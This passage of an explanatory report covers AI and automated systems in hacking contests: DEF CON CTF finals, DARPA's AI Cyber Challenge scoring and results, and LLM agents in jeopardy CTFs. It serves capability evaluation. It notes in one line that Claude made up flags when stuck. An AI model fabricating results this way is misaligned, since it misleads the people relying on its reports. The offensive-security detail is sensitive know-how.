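Mayhem finished last, but only 1,321 points behind Samurai, the next-lowest team. LegitBS reports that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Shellphish's human players, whose machine had lost to Mayhem in the Cyber Grand Challenge, beat it by about 6,000 points.

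These totals probably make the weaker teams look better than they were. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, an idle machine would have scored about 95% as much as the winner. If LegitBS kept that scoring formula along with the rest of the format, much of Mayhem's total could have come from services that stayed up. Scores were more spread out at DEF CON, though. Mayhem scored 63% of the winner's total, while the last machine in the Cyber Grand Challenge scored 87%. Stronger attackers would widen the gap because their victims lose more points, but the two contests also differed in length and number of teams.

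LegitBS had told some teams that the system would rerun each proof of vulnerability in later rounds, but it failed to do so during the contest. The organisers corrected the error afterwards by running the game again. Teams had therefore seen incorrect scores while playing, and some might have played differently with the right ones.

LegitBS did not explain Mayhem's last place. G5 Cyber Security's *A supercomputer is taking on humans in a hacking contest* summarises a news report from during the contest, which said that Mayhem was struggling to detect some flaws the human teams had already found. Walker had based his forecast on the strength of the human teams, whom he called masters on their home turf. Mayhem had been built for the contest's platform, but some of the humans knew it well too. Nighswander had worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge for two years before leading PPP to victory. A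 technical fault is also possible, since Mayhem had stopped working properly halfway through the machine final the day before, but neither LegitBS nor the summary mentions one.

In the 2016 final, Mayhem faced people who could study its patches, record its attacks and change their plans overnight. No language model is known to have competed under those conditions in the 2025 final.

### The 2025 final and the challenge "ico"

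By 2025 the final was back on ordinary servers, with software that had not been simplified for machines. Twelve teams played over two and a half days. According to SRLabs, the attack-defense network ran from 10:00 to 17:00 on the first two days and for two hours on the last, and teams could keep working on exploits and patches overnight. A team might have 30 or more players, some connecting remotely. Much of the work was reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. One compiled program of about three megabytes contained more than ten challenges.

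The final also had two side contests. In King of the Hill, teams competed on a shared task that changed every few hours. For example, they might have to write the shortest piece of code that reads a flag, with more byte values forbidden each time. LiveCTF was a knockout tournament in which one player from each of two teams raced to solve the same puzzle in front of an online audience.

The CTF player Wil Gibbs reported that a language model solved "ico", one of the final's challenges, almost entirely by itself after strong players had spent about four hours on it. This is impressive given that Anthropic's model Claude had failed in the event's qualifier in April. However, the model's speed can't be compared directly with the players', because anything they had learned about the program in those four hours could have helped whoever then used the model.

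The model contributed the solution to the "ico" challenge, a task that does not require an opponent. Every team starts with the same program, so a model searching it for a way in has a fixed target, at least until rivals install patches. Once a team has an exploit, it has to run it against eleven rivals every round, disguise it so that they cannot copy it, and change it when a patch blocks it, while keeping its own copy of the program safe and working. Ordinary scripts can handle the repetition. SRLabs's player describes one that attacked every team each round and submitted the captured flags. The "ico" solution is little evidence of how well a model would handle the tasks that depend on what rivals do.

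Include Security, a security testing firm, reports in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) that teams solved two challenges in the 2025 final with major help from language models, and that the models were not particularly useful for the rest. The firm does not name the two, but "ico" is presumably one of them.

A second-stage challenge from the same final shows how much a team can gain from its opponents. Players had to upload a song that would break a simulated laptop as it recorded the sound. SRLabs's player and teammates soon saw that the program could go on using its simulated hard disk after discarding it from memory, but they could not make this happen. Then they tried an audio file captured from another team, and it worked. They learned only afterwards that the designers had borrowed the idea from research on real disks, in which certain sounds set off the shock sensors and stop the disk from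 writing. In the challenge, sixteen failed writes triggered the flaw. The team still had to build the rest of the exploit, but it did not have to solve the strangest part, finding the right sound. A model given only the program would have had to find that sound itself.

### An agent in the LiveCTF tournament

The most visible AI success of the 2025 final came in LiveCTF, which the team Blue Water won with an agent running in the background while its player tried to solve each puzzle by hand. SRLabs's player credits the agent with three solutions in five matches, while Gibbs counts two. In one match the agent submitted the flag while the player was still working, and DEF CON says the player learned of the win from a judge.

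Blue Water published few details about its agent. SRLabs's player gathered from the video streams that it was based on Devin, an AI software engineer, and that about ten copies were running at once. Some competitors thought this came close to cheating, but the rules allowed it.

LiveCTF is a race between two players to solve a fixed puzzle, and neither can attack the other or alter the puzzle. The organisers choose puzzles that a top player can solve in under about an hour, and running ten agents on one of them carries no penalty. The agent clearly helped Blue Water win this side contest. Its effect on the overall result is harder to judge, because Blue Water finished second. First place went to a joint team that included PPP, which won for the fourth year in a row (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025).

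### The 2026 final

Before the 2026 contest, DEF CON's organisers called Blue Water's agent an exciting novelty and said they expected such agents to be the norm that year. The contest had new organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, who had won the previous four finals as players. According to UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), the May qualifier kept the usual jeopardy format, with King of the Hill and LiveCTF among the categories. Agents could therefore affect which teams reached the final even if they were of little use in it.

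In April, Include Security judged that AI still needed human help to solve most challenges at the hardest contests, including DEF CON. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told the firm that models had trouble with poorly documented software internals, especially where the documentation contradicted the code. That assessment was soon out of date. By the summer, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) described newer models that could solve medium-hard jeopardy puzzles at the first attempt, and called the 2025 final an early warning.

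Debono, who works at the security firm OtterSec, doubts that switching to attack-defense contests would solve the problem, and argues that the best exploits and patches often do not decide them. Teams also win through preparation, exploiting the scoring rules, disguising their programs or copying attacks automatically, and AI can speed some of this up. This is a useful objection to the idea that attack-defense results are a purer measure of skill. An agent could therefore help a team against live opponents without finding any flaws itself, for example by rebuilding a rival's exploit from captured traffic.

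The 2026 final introduced a "rebate" rule, according to Georgia Tech, nine of whose students and researchers played for Blue Water. A team whose flag was stolen could get back part of the points by recovering that flag from recorded network traffic. Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student, built and maintained a service to do this for Blue Water. The rule gave teams a reason to study attacks they had failed to stop, and gave attackers another reason to hide what they sent.

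Blue Water won with 578,103 points, after three consecutive second-place finishes. 0x4b52 came second with 454,797, and SuperDiceCodeLovers third with 425,686. The challenges included a custom computer architecture, a programming language made of bird emoji, and the defense of a web browser from 1994. Models have few existing examples of invented systems like the first two, though Georgia Tech does not say whether the organisers chose them for that reason.

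No reliable public account describes the 2026 final's rules on AI or how the teams used agents, so there is not enough evidence to credit Blue Water's victory to its agents, even though they had succeeded the year before.

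## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025: finding and repairing flaws with no attacker

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), DARPA again asked teams to build fully automatic cyber reasoning systems. This time the systems could use large language models, they worked on real open-source software, and nobody attacked them. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and announced the results in August 2025 at the same DEF CON where Blue Water's agent won its LiveCTF matches. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits, whose machine had narrowly missed the 2016 final, won $3 million. Theori, a company with staff in the US and South Korea, won $1.5 million.

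### What the systems had to do

AIxCC gave competing systems the source code of software that people use, such as the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox, whereas the machines of 2016 worked on small compiled programs for an artificial operating system. Team Atlanta's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes the 2016 contest as a proof of concept and AIxCC as an attempt to produce practical tools, which is why finalists had to publish their systems.

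Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had access to the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database, and they held discussions with every team. They are not neutral, since they include members of Team Atlanta, two rival teams and the company that organised the contest, but they report plenty that is unflattering to Team Atlanta, the winner.

A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. The scored final opened in June 2025, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching software, explains that teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems, so one unhandled fault could end a team's contest.

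The organisers set 48 scored challenges based on 24 projects, ranging from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million. They planted 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. In 16 of the challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the system had 12 hours to search. The other 32 came with a recent change to the code, and the system had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Some challenges had no planted flaw and tested only whether a system could find real ones.

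Every scored challenge included at least one harness, a small program that passes any data it receives to part of the project. A proof of vulnerability was an input that crashed the project when sent through a harness. This was a much easier requirement to meet than in 2016, when a crash alone earned nothing. Many crashes are useless to an attacker, or become useful only after much more work.

Systems could also submit patches. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, in the format that automatic code checkers use, and the systems had to label each one true or false. A system could also submit a bundle, which linked a proof, a patch and a bug report that it had classed as concerning the same flaw.

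### How speed and accuracy affected the score

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives most of the points to repairs:

| Submission | Maximum points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | Crashes the project reliably when the organisers run it |
| Patch | 6 | Removes at least one known flaw and passes the functional tests |
| Assessment of a bug report | 1 | Correctly judges whether the report is true |
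| Bundle | 7 | Correctly links a proof, a patch and a bug report |

Proofs, patches and assessments lose value with time. The multiplier for a proof or patch is

**0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)**

so an immediate submission earns full points and a last-minute one earns half. For an assessment, the clock starts when the organisers send the report. A bundle is worth half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking a bug report. If any link is wrong, the bundle's value becomes negative.

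The total for each challenge is then multiplied by

**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

where r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. Duplicate proofs do not count against a system. Neither do patches that build but fail the functional tests, because real developers also revise a patch after a failed test. Useless or duplicate patches do count.

In a 12-hour challenge with one flaw and no bug report, for example, a system would earn 1.75 points for a proof submitted after three hours and 4.5 for a working patch submitted after six. A bundle linking the two would add 3.125, for a total of 9.375. One wrong extra patch would lower r to 0.75 and the total by about 0.04 points. Three wrong patches would lower the total by 0.6 points, and nine would lower it by almost 3.

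The formula therefore lowered a system's score substantially only if it guessed in bulk. A correct patch for a second flaw would earn at least 3 points even at the deadline, so a single speculative patch was worth submitting even if it had only a 2% chance of being correct.

The rules allowed disqualification for patches that hide a flaw, such as one that stops a program from freeing the same memory twice by never freeing memory. An idle system scored zero in AIxCC but would have come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. AIxCC had no equivalent of the downtime that had so heavily penalized patching in 2016, because the patched programs were not serving anyone.

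### How little the teams could affect each other

The network rules alone made an attack-defense contest impossible. During the final, a system could reach the organisers' server, approved language models and whatever it needed to build the projects, but it had no connection to its rivals. DARPA also prohibited using a competitor's resources or tampering with the contest's infrastructure. The code under examination stayed the same throughout, and the organisers tested each patch separately against the original version, so one team's patch never made another team's target harder to break.

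Teams had one indirect form of contact. After a challenge closed, the organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and every proof that any team had submitted for the same flaw. Suppose the patch in the example above stops the system's own crashing input, but a rival's different input still reaches the flaw and crashes the program. The patch then scores nothing, and the bundle loses most of its value or turns negative. The system's total falls from 9.4 points to 2.6 at most.

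In *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the teams published shortly before the results, Trail of Bits says its system tested proofs against patches and submitted proofs that might break a rival's repair. But the rules didn't let it see rivals' repairs, so it could only guess which inputs they had overlooked. The rival couldn't see the proof and improve its patch either, so neither side faced a live opponent. Other teams' proofs could also help a system, since a patch for a real flaw that nobody had planted scored only if someone had proved that the flaw existed.

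The teams did not compete directly on speed either. The multiplier depended on the time left before the deadline, with no bonus for beating another team, so apart from the patch tests, each team would have scored the same if it had competed alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one idea for future contests, a format in which systems attack competitors' patches.

### How Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck worked

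Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the principle that a technique is worth including if it finds something the others miss. Trail of Bits divided Buttercup's work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori gave language models the most freedom in its system, RoboDuck, where agents worked through a list of suspected flaws one by one. Tyler Nighswander, who had captained PPP against Mayhem in 2016, represented Theori in the discussions with Zhang and colleagues.

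All three systems ran ordinary fuzzers on many processors at once. They also used language models to read the code and write Python scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers. These scripts help most with complicated file formats, because a model can work out the format from the source code, while a fuzzer rarely produces a valid file by chance. Atlantis also used models to write input grammars and programs that altered inputs. It was the only one of the seven finalists to combine fuzzing with symbolic execution, as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had in 2016.

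**Investigating suspicious code.** RoboDuck began with the output of Infer, a tool that looks for likely errors without running the program, and with a language model's reading of the code. According to Trail of Bits, this produced thousands of candidates. A model then assessed each one, and the system used the probability the model assigned to its answer as a measure of confidence that took little computation. For a promising candidate, one agent worked out how to make the program reach the suspect code and another tried to make it crash there. The system sent failed attempts to the fuzzers, since an input that almost triggers a flaw is a good starting point. Atlantis ran a similar process beside its fuzzers. Buttercup skipped the list of candidates and let its agent decide where to look.

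Atlantis wrote patches with eight agents of different designs, including two existing coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent, and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Buttercup used four agents in sequence to diagnose the cause of the flaw, choose a strategy, write the patch and, if the patch failed, work out why. Its developer, Trail of Bits, chose mid-priced models over the most capable reasoning models because it thought the individual steps were simple enough. RoboDuck's patch-writing agent could send questions about the code to another agent.

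Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck all rebuilt the patched program, reran the crashing input and ran the project's tests. Atlantis used one crashing input while drafting, to save time, and then checked the finished patch against all of them. Buttercup tried up to 15 variants throughout, and RoboDuck tried every input it had.

**Deciding what to submit.** Atlantis and Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws they had proved. Trail of Bits, working from interviews with its rivals, says Team Atlanta had built the ability to submit patches without proof but switched it off to protect its accuracy. RoboDuck did submit patches without proof, up to two for every patch backed by one. It waited at least 45 minutes before doing so and took account of how well its proven patches were doing. Atlantis and Buttercup also endorsed a bug report only if it matched one of their own proofs, so they could never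 earn points for calling one false. RoboDuck called a report false if it matched nothing on its list, and changed its answer if new evidence turned up.

### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the ceremony slides by programme manager Carney, lists the points for each kind of submission. The penalty column below is the difference between the sum of these points and the final score.

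| Team | Proofs | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
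| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori probably lost second place and $1.5 million because of its guessing. It was 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty and almost 9 behind afterwards. Only 32% of its counted patches were accurate, compared with 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, and suspect that Theori's system, RoboDuck, was generating patches in parallel without checking properly for duplicates. The way the system carried out its policy of patching unproved flaws may have hurt its score more than the policy itself.

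According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the gap between first place and the rest arose because Atlantis kept working while several rivals broke down. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup stopped making progress after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase with 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, enough to fill a terabyte of disk. The teams had rehearsed three times, but the first rehearsal involved only two challenges, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

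Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory early on and never recovered. The system's output was almost entirely proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them. Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, while still reporting that it was running.

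Like Mayhem's breakdown in 2016, these faults make the ranking a poor guide to how well each design finds flaws. There was again only one scored final (Trail of Bits, *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!*, 2025). A high score shows that a team's methods worked, but a low score could reflect either weak methods or a full disk, and Zhang and colleagues say the surviving logs aren't enough to tell which.

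### What language models added to ordinary tools

To get around this problem, Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of the challenges themselves. They ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on each vulnerable harness three times, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more structure and many flaws make a program hang instead of crashing it.

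For patches, the researchers tried two simple agents. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code repaired 33 flaws, and a basic search-and-patch program taken from Atlantis repaired 31. The language models for the whole patching experiment cost about $340. These agents had an easier job than the contestants, because they were given a working proof for every flaw and did not have to handle dozens of tasks at once. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

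Together, the contestants proved 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges that came with a code change. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, short enough for a model to read closely and reason about what input would trigger a flaw. Other flaws could be reached only by passing checks that give a fuzzer no sign of progress. In one Java compression library, for example, the dangerous file path reached the vulnerable code only after URL decoding. A model can read the decoding step and encode the path to match.

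Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement. Buttercup and RoboDuck used mostly basic fuzzing, yet both found flaws that fuzzing alone could not. The two teams that used a conventional method for steering fuzzers towards changed code found nothing in those challenges that the others missed. This is decent circumstantial evidence, but nobody has yet rerun the systems without the models.

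The systems still struggled with longer chains of reasoning. None proved a flaw in curl whose trigger was an input encrypted with AES and then encoded as text, probably because small errors accumulated. Several systems failed for a simpler reason on a flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, that caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof up to 100 times, but these systems tried their valid proofs once, saw no crash and discarded them.

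The lack of an opponent matters most for the patches. Two experts reviewed patches from the simple agents that had all passed the automatic checks, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open. Others stopped the crash by changing what the program did. For example, one patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Zhang and colleagues put the equivalent error rate at 16% for Atlantis and 21% for Buttercup.

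AIxCC could catch an incomplete patch if one of the collected proofs happened to use the route it left open. A live attacker could read the patch and search for such a route, as the Cyber Grand Challenge's rules had allowed. The AIxCC scores are therefore better evidence of whether a system could pass a fixed set of tests than of whether its repairs would have held against an attacker.

### The headline numbers

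The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Some sources give these as 77% and 61%, and others as 86% and 68%, because the total number of planted flaws was revised. The lower percentages are based on the total of 70 in Carney's slides. DARPA later reviewed the challenges, concluded that there had been 63, and corrected its announcement.

DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, so the 25% that DARPA gives for that round is also a share of all the flaws.

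| Measure | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 15 of 22 (68%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the improvement was therefore in finding flaws. In 2024, the systems already patched about two-thirds of the flaws they found.

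It is unknown how much of the gain came from better AI, because the task also changed. The semifinal used only five projects, including the Linux kernel, and *Direction for Detection* (2024) explains that teams had to identify the exact code change that introduced each flaw. They also had to prove a flaw existed before they could earn credit for patching it. For the final, DARPA dropped the proof requirement, switched to projects with a standard setup, and gave teams larger budgets and more time.

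These totals also combine the results of seven systems, which overlapped a great deal. Atlantis, the best of them, earned points for 43 proofs and 31 patches, including those for real flaws, according to Zhang and colleagues. Someone running only one system would have found and repaired noticeably fewer flaws than the totals suggest.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11 of them, all in Java. The maintainers of one project had independently found and repaired one of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, but do not explain why their figures differ from DARPA's. At least ten of the 25 made a Java program run out of memory or stack space, which an attacker can usually exploit only to crash the program. Every team found at least one unplanted flaw, whereas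 in the semifinal all the teams together had found one.

Carney gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task, counting each proof, patch, assessment or bundle as a task. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so that average implies about 2,360 successes. The tallies of Zhang and colleagues add up to only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, which would make the average over $800. Repeated proofs of the same flaw, such as Lacrosse's 1,200, probably explain most of the difference between the two counts.

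Cost per correct patch is a more useful measure for anyone considering running such a system. Including the cost of finding the flaws, Atlantis spent about $3,300 per correct patch, Buttercup $2,100 and RoboDuck $1,600. These sums are still small compared with the cost of a skilled engineer's time, but they are far more than $152.

DARPA also reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Much of that appears to be the same code counted repeatedly, since seven of the challenges used versions of Wireshark, each nearly five million lines long.

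### The published systems and newer models

All seven teams published their systems, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical infrastructure. However, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that had been shut down after the contest. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a framework that runs on local machines and moved Atlantis onto it. Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

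General-purpose models have since become much better at finding and repairing bugs. Zhang and colleagues call the performance of early 2026 models such as Claude Mythos Preview "striking", and expect stronger models to let future systems do the same job with far less software built around the models.

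## Autonomous agents entered in human capture-the-flag events in 2025

In 2025, developers also entered agents built on general-purpose models in jeopardy-style contests for humans, where every puzzle was a fixed target. Newer models have since overtaken all the models used in these contests.

### AI vs. Humans

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Hack The Box, a company that runs a hacking practice site, held AI vs. Humans on 14–16 March 2025. CTFtime lists it as a 48-hour contest with a $7,500 prize pool and only cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles, from "Very Easy" to "Medium". Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that they chose puzzles an agent could solve without connecting to another machine. They wanted AI to solve about half of the 20 puzzles, and set the difficulty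 by testing React&Plan, one of Palisade's agents, on older puzzles.

The agents did much better than that:

| Agent | Puzzles solved | Place | How it was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20th | Custom scaffold, about 500 hours of work |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21st | Off-the-shelf Claude Code with a CTF prompt |
| FCT | 19 | 30th | Entry from a leading AI lab |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33rd | Two existing agents with adjusted prompts, 17 hours of work |
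| Cyagent | 18 | 34th | Entry from academic researchers |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65th | Entry from an individual |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66th | Palisade's earlier agent |

CAI comes from Alias Robotics, the security company behind several of the papers on contests between agents. The company spent 500 hours on CAI, which finished one place ahead of Claude Code with a suitable prompt, so the puzzles were probably too easy to show how much a better scaffold helps. The agents entered may not have been the best available, since Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none accepted.

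Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. CAI missed one and placed 20th, the highest rank possible without solving them all. No agent solved the last puzzle. According to Anthropic, only about 14% of the human teams did, the lowest share for any puzzle. Hack The Box suggests two possible reasons the agents failed but has confirmed neither. The code may have been heavily scrambled, or the solution may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, which agents supposedly cannot do because they only read code. That limitation is doubtful, since Claude Code and CAI both run commands.

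On the puzzles they solved, the agents were about as fast as the best human teams. CAI solved a puzzle called ThreeKeys first, four minutes ahead of the next team, which was human. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reports that in one 20-puzzle contest, evidently this one, Claude solved 11 puzzles in ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles at once. Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house, and Anthropic calculates that it would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. Petrov and Volkov were impressed that people could keep up and asked some of them how they did it. The players attributed their speed to years of experience with the standard techniques for such puzzles.

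### How many teams and agents took part

Published accounts disagree about how many teams competed. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 (152 human and six AI) solved at least one puzzle. Their table lists seven agents because Palisade's team ran two. Hack The Box reports 403 human teams, but that is the number of all registrations. Anthropic gives 161 teams, and *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper from CAI's developers, gives 163. Both are probably slightly different counts of the active teams.

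Hack The Box and Anthropic also count eight AI teams. Hack The Box says five of them solved 19 puzzles, but Palisade's table lists only four that did. Anthropic ranks Claude fourth among the AI teams. Claude was almost certainly the agent called FCT, because FCT was the only entry from a leading lab and finished 30th, the place Anthropic reports. But Palisade's table ranks FCT third. The accounts are consistent if the table omits one agent that solved 19 puzzles and finished above 30th.

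### Cyber Apocalypse: 20 puzzles out of 62

Five days later, three of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's annual contest, which ran from 21 to 26 March. It had 62 puzzles in 11 categories. Palisade also entered a fourth agent, based on the coding tool Aider, which solved three puzzles. The other three did far worse than before:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse | Place in Cyber Apocalypse |
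|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 | 859th |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 | 2,496th |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 | 3,199th |

One reason is that about two-thirds of the new puzzles required the agent to interact with another machine. Petrov and Volkov blame their agents' poor results on this requirement, which they say Palisade's scaffold was not designed for. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Palisade's Claude Code agent solved at most five of the approximately 21 puzzles that needed no outside machine. That is about a quarter, compared with 95% of the earlier set. The puzzles it failed to solve were probably harder, or came from categories that the first contest had left out.

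CAI's scaffold could attack other machines, but it was better at self-contained puzzles. *CAI* (2025), its developers' first paper on the agent, compares it with the fastest human on each task from Hack The Box's practice site. CAI was faster on 15 of 18 single puzzles but only one of 11 "machines", which are whole computers that a player breaks into in several steps. The machines took CAI 27 hours in total, compared with 16 for the fastest humans.

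CAI ranked low in Cyber Apocalypse because its developers switched it off after three hours of a five-day contest. It was then 22nd, with 30 of the 77 flags (some puzzles had more than one), and 837 teams later overtook it. Its final rank is therefore poor evidence of how much it could have solved. The developers had also stopped CAI after three hours in the earlier AI vs. Humans contest, where it slipped from 6th to 20th. They present the 30 flags as a clear improvement on the 19 it captured in the same time at that contest, but it solved only one more puzzle (20, up from 19), and the puzzles were different.

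### How long a task the agents could solve

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the agents' 50% time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If agents solve 90% of the puzzles that take people ten minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take six hours, their horizon is one hour. The AI vs. Humans results were little use for this estimate because the agents had solved nearly all the puzzles.

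For the human comparison, Hack The Box measures the median participant's time from first opening a puzzle's files, or starting its server, to submitting the flag. The resulting estimate was about one hour, which changed somewhat depending on which human teams Petrov and Volkov treated as experts but stayed in the same range.

These human solve times are rough estimates. The clock keeps running while a player sleeps or works on another puzzle, which inflates the times. They also exclude people who never found the flag, which makes hard puzzles look quicker to solve than they are. CAI's early stop probably lowered the estimate too. Petrov and Volkov say agents could "reliably" solve hour-long puzzles, but that word is too strong for a 50% success rate.

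Later estimates are higher. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research estimated the horizon of two 2026 models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at about three hours of expert work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. These studies used different tasks and human timings than Palisade did, so comparing Lyptus's three hours with Palisade's one hour doesn't give a growth rate.

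### Claude's fast starts and long stalls

For the first few of Claude's five jeopardy contests in 2025, Anthropic's most advanced model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Axios.

| Contest | Date | Puzzles solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | 0 | None |
| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | 0 | None |
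| Airbnb | 24–26 June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

PicoCTF is mainly for school and college students, while PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier attract the strongest teams in the world. Claude did much worse in these harder events than in PicoCTF. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams. Lucas (2025), the Anthropic researcher who first entered Claude in PicoCTF, recalls in *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* that Claude made up flags when it got stuck.

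Claude's progress slowed most clearly at the Airbnb event, an invitation-only contest for technology companies. It solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th. Similarly, in AI vs. Humans, Claude solved 16 puzzles in its first 20 minutes and then only three more.

Running several copies at once helps explain the fast starts, since each copy can take a different easy puzzle. More copies help less once only hard puzzles remain. In long contests, the full record would also exceed the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can handle at once. Anthropic had Claude summarize its progress whenever the window was nearly full and continue from the summary. This generally worked, but a summary can omit a detail needed to solve a hard puzzle. Human teams can spend two days learning how an unfamiliar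 program works and remember most of it.

Better tools also improved Claude's results. During PicoCTF, it progressed most slowly while a researcher copied puzzles into the ordinary chat website by hand. It did far better when it could run commands in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools. Claude worked on different puzzles in each period, so this was not a controlled comparison. Better command-line tools also helped it in the collegiate defense events.

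In a cleaner test of the tools, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) ran four scaffolds, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 new puzzles that student teams were solving in a 24-hour campus contest. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 in model fees. Scaffolds with restricted or fixed tools tended to stall early, while those that planned ahead and could work with interactive programs kept scoring. But with weaker models, every scaffold did about equally badly.

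### GPT-5 in harder contests

Claude scored zero at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, but OpenAI's GPT-5 soon did better in other contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) tested the model in three contests, including ASIS CTF and corCTF, two of the year's highest-rated. GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved anything in the ASIS qualifier, and was in the top three for a third of the event. It finished 49th of 474 at corCTF and 43rd of 518 in the snakeCTF qualifier.

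GPT-5 worked less autonomously than the agents in AI vs. Humans. The researchers either pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution, then corrected it when they showed it the error message.

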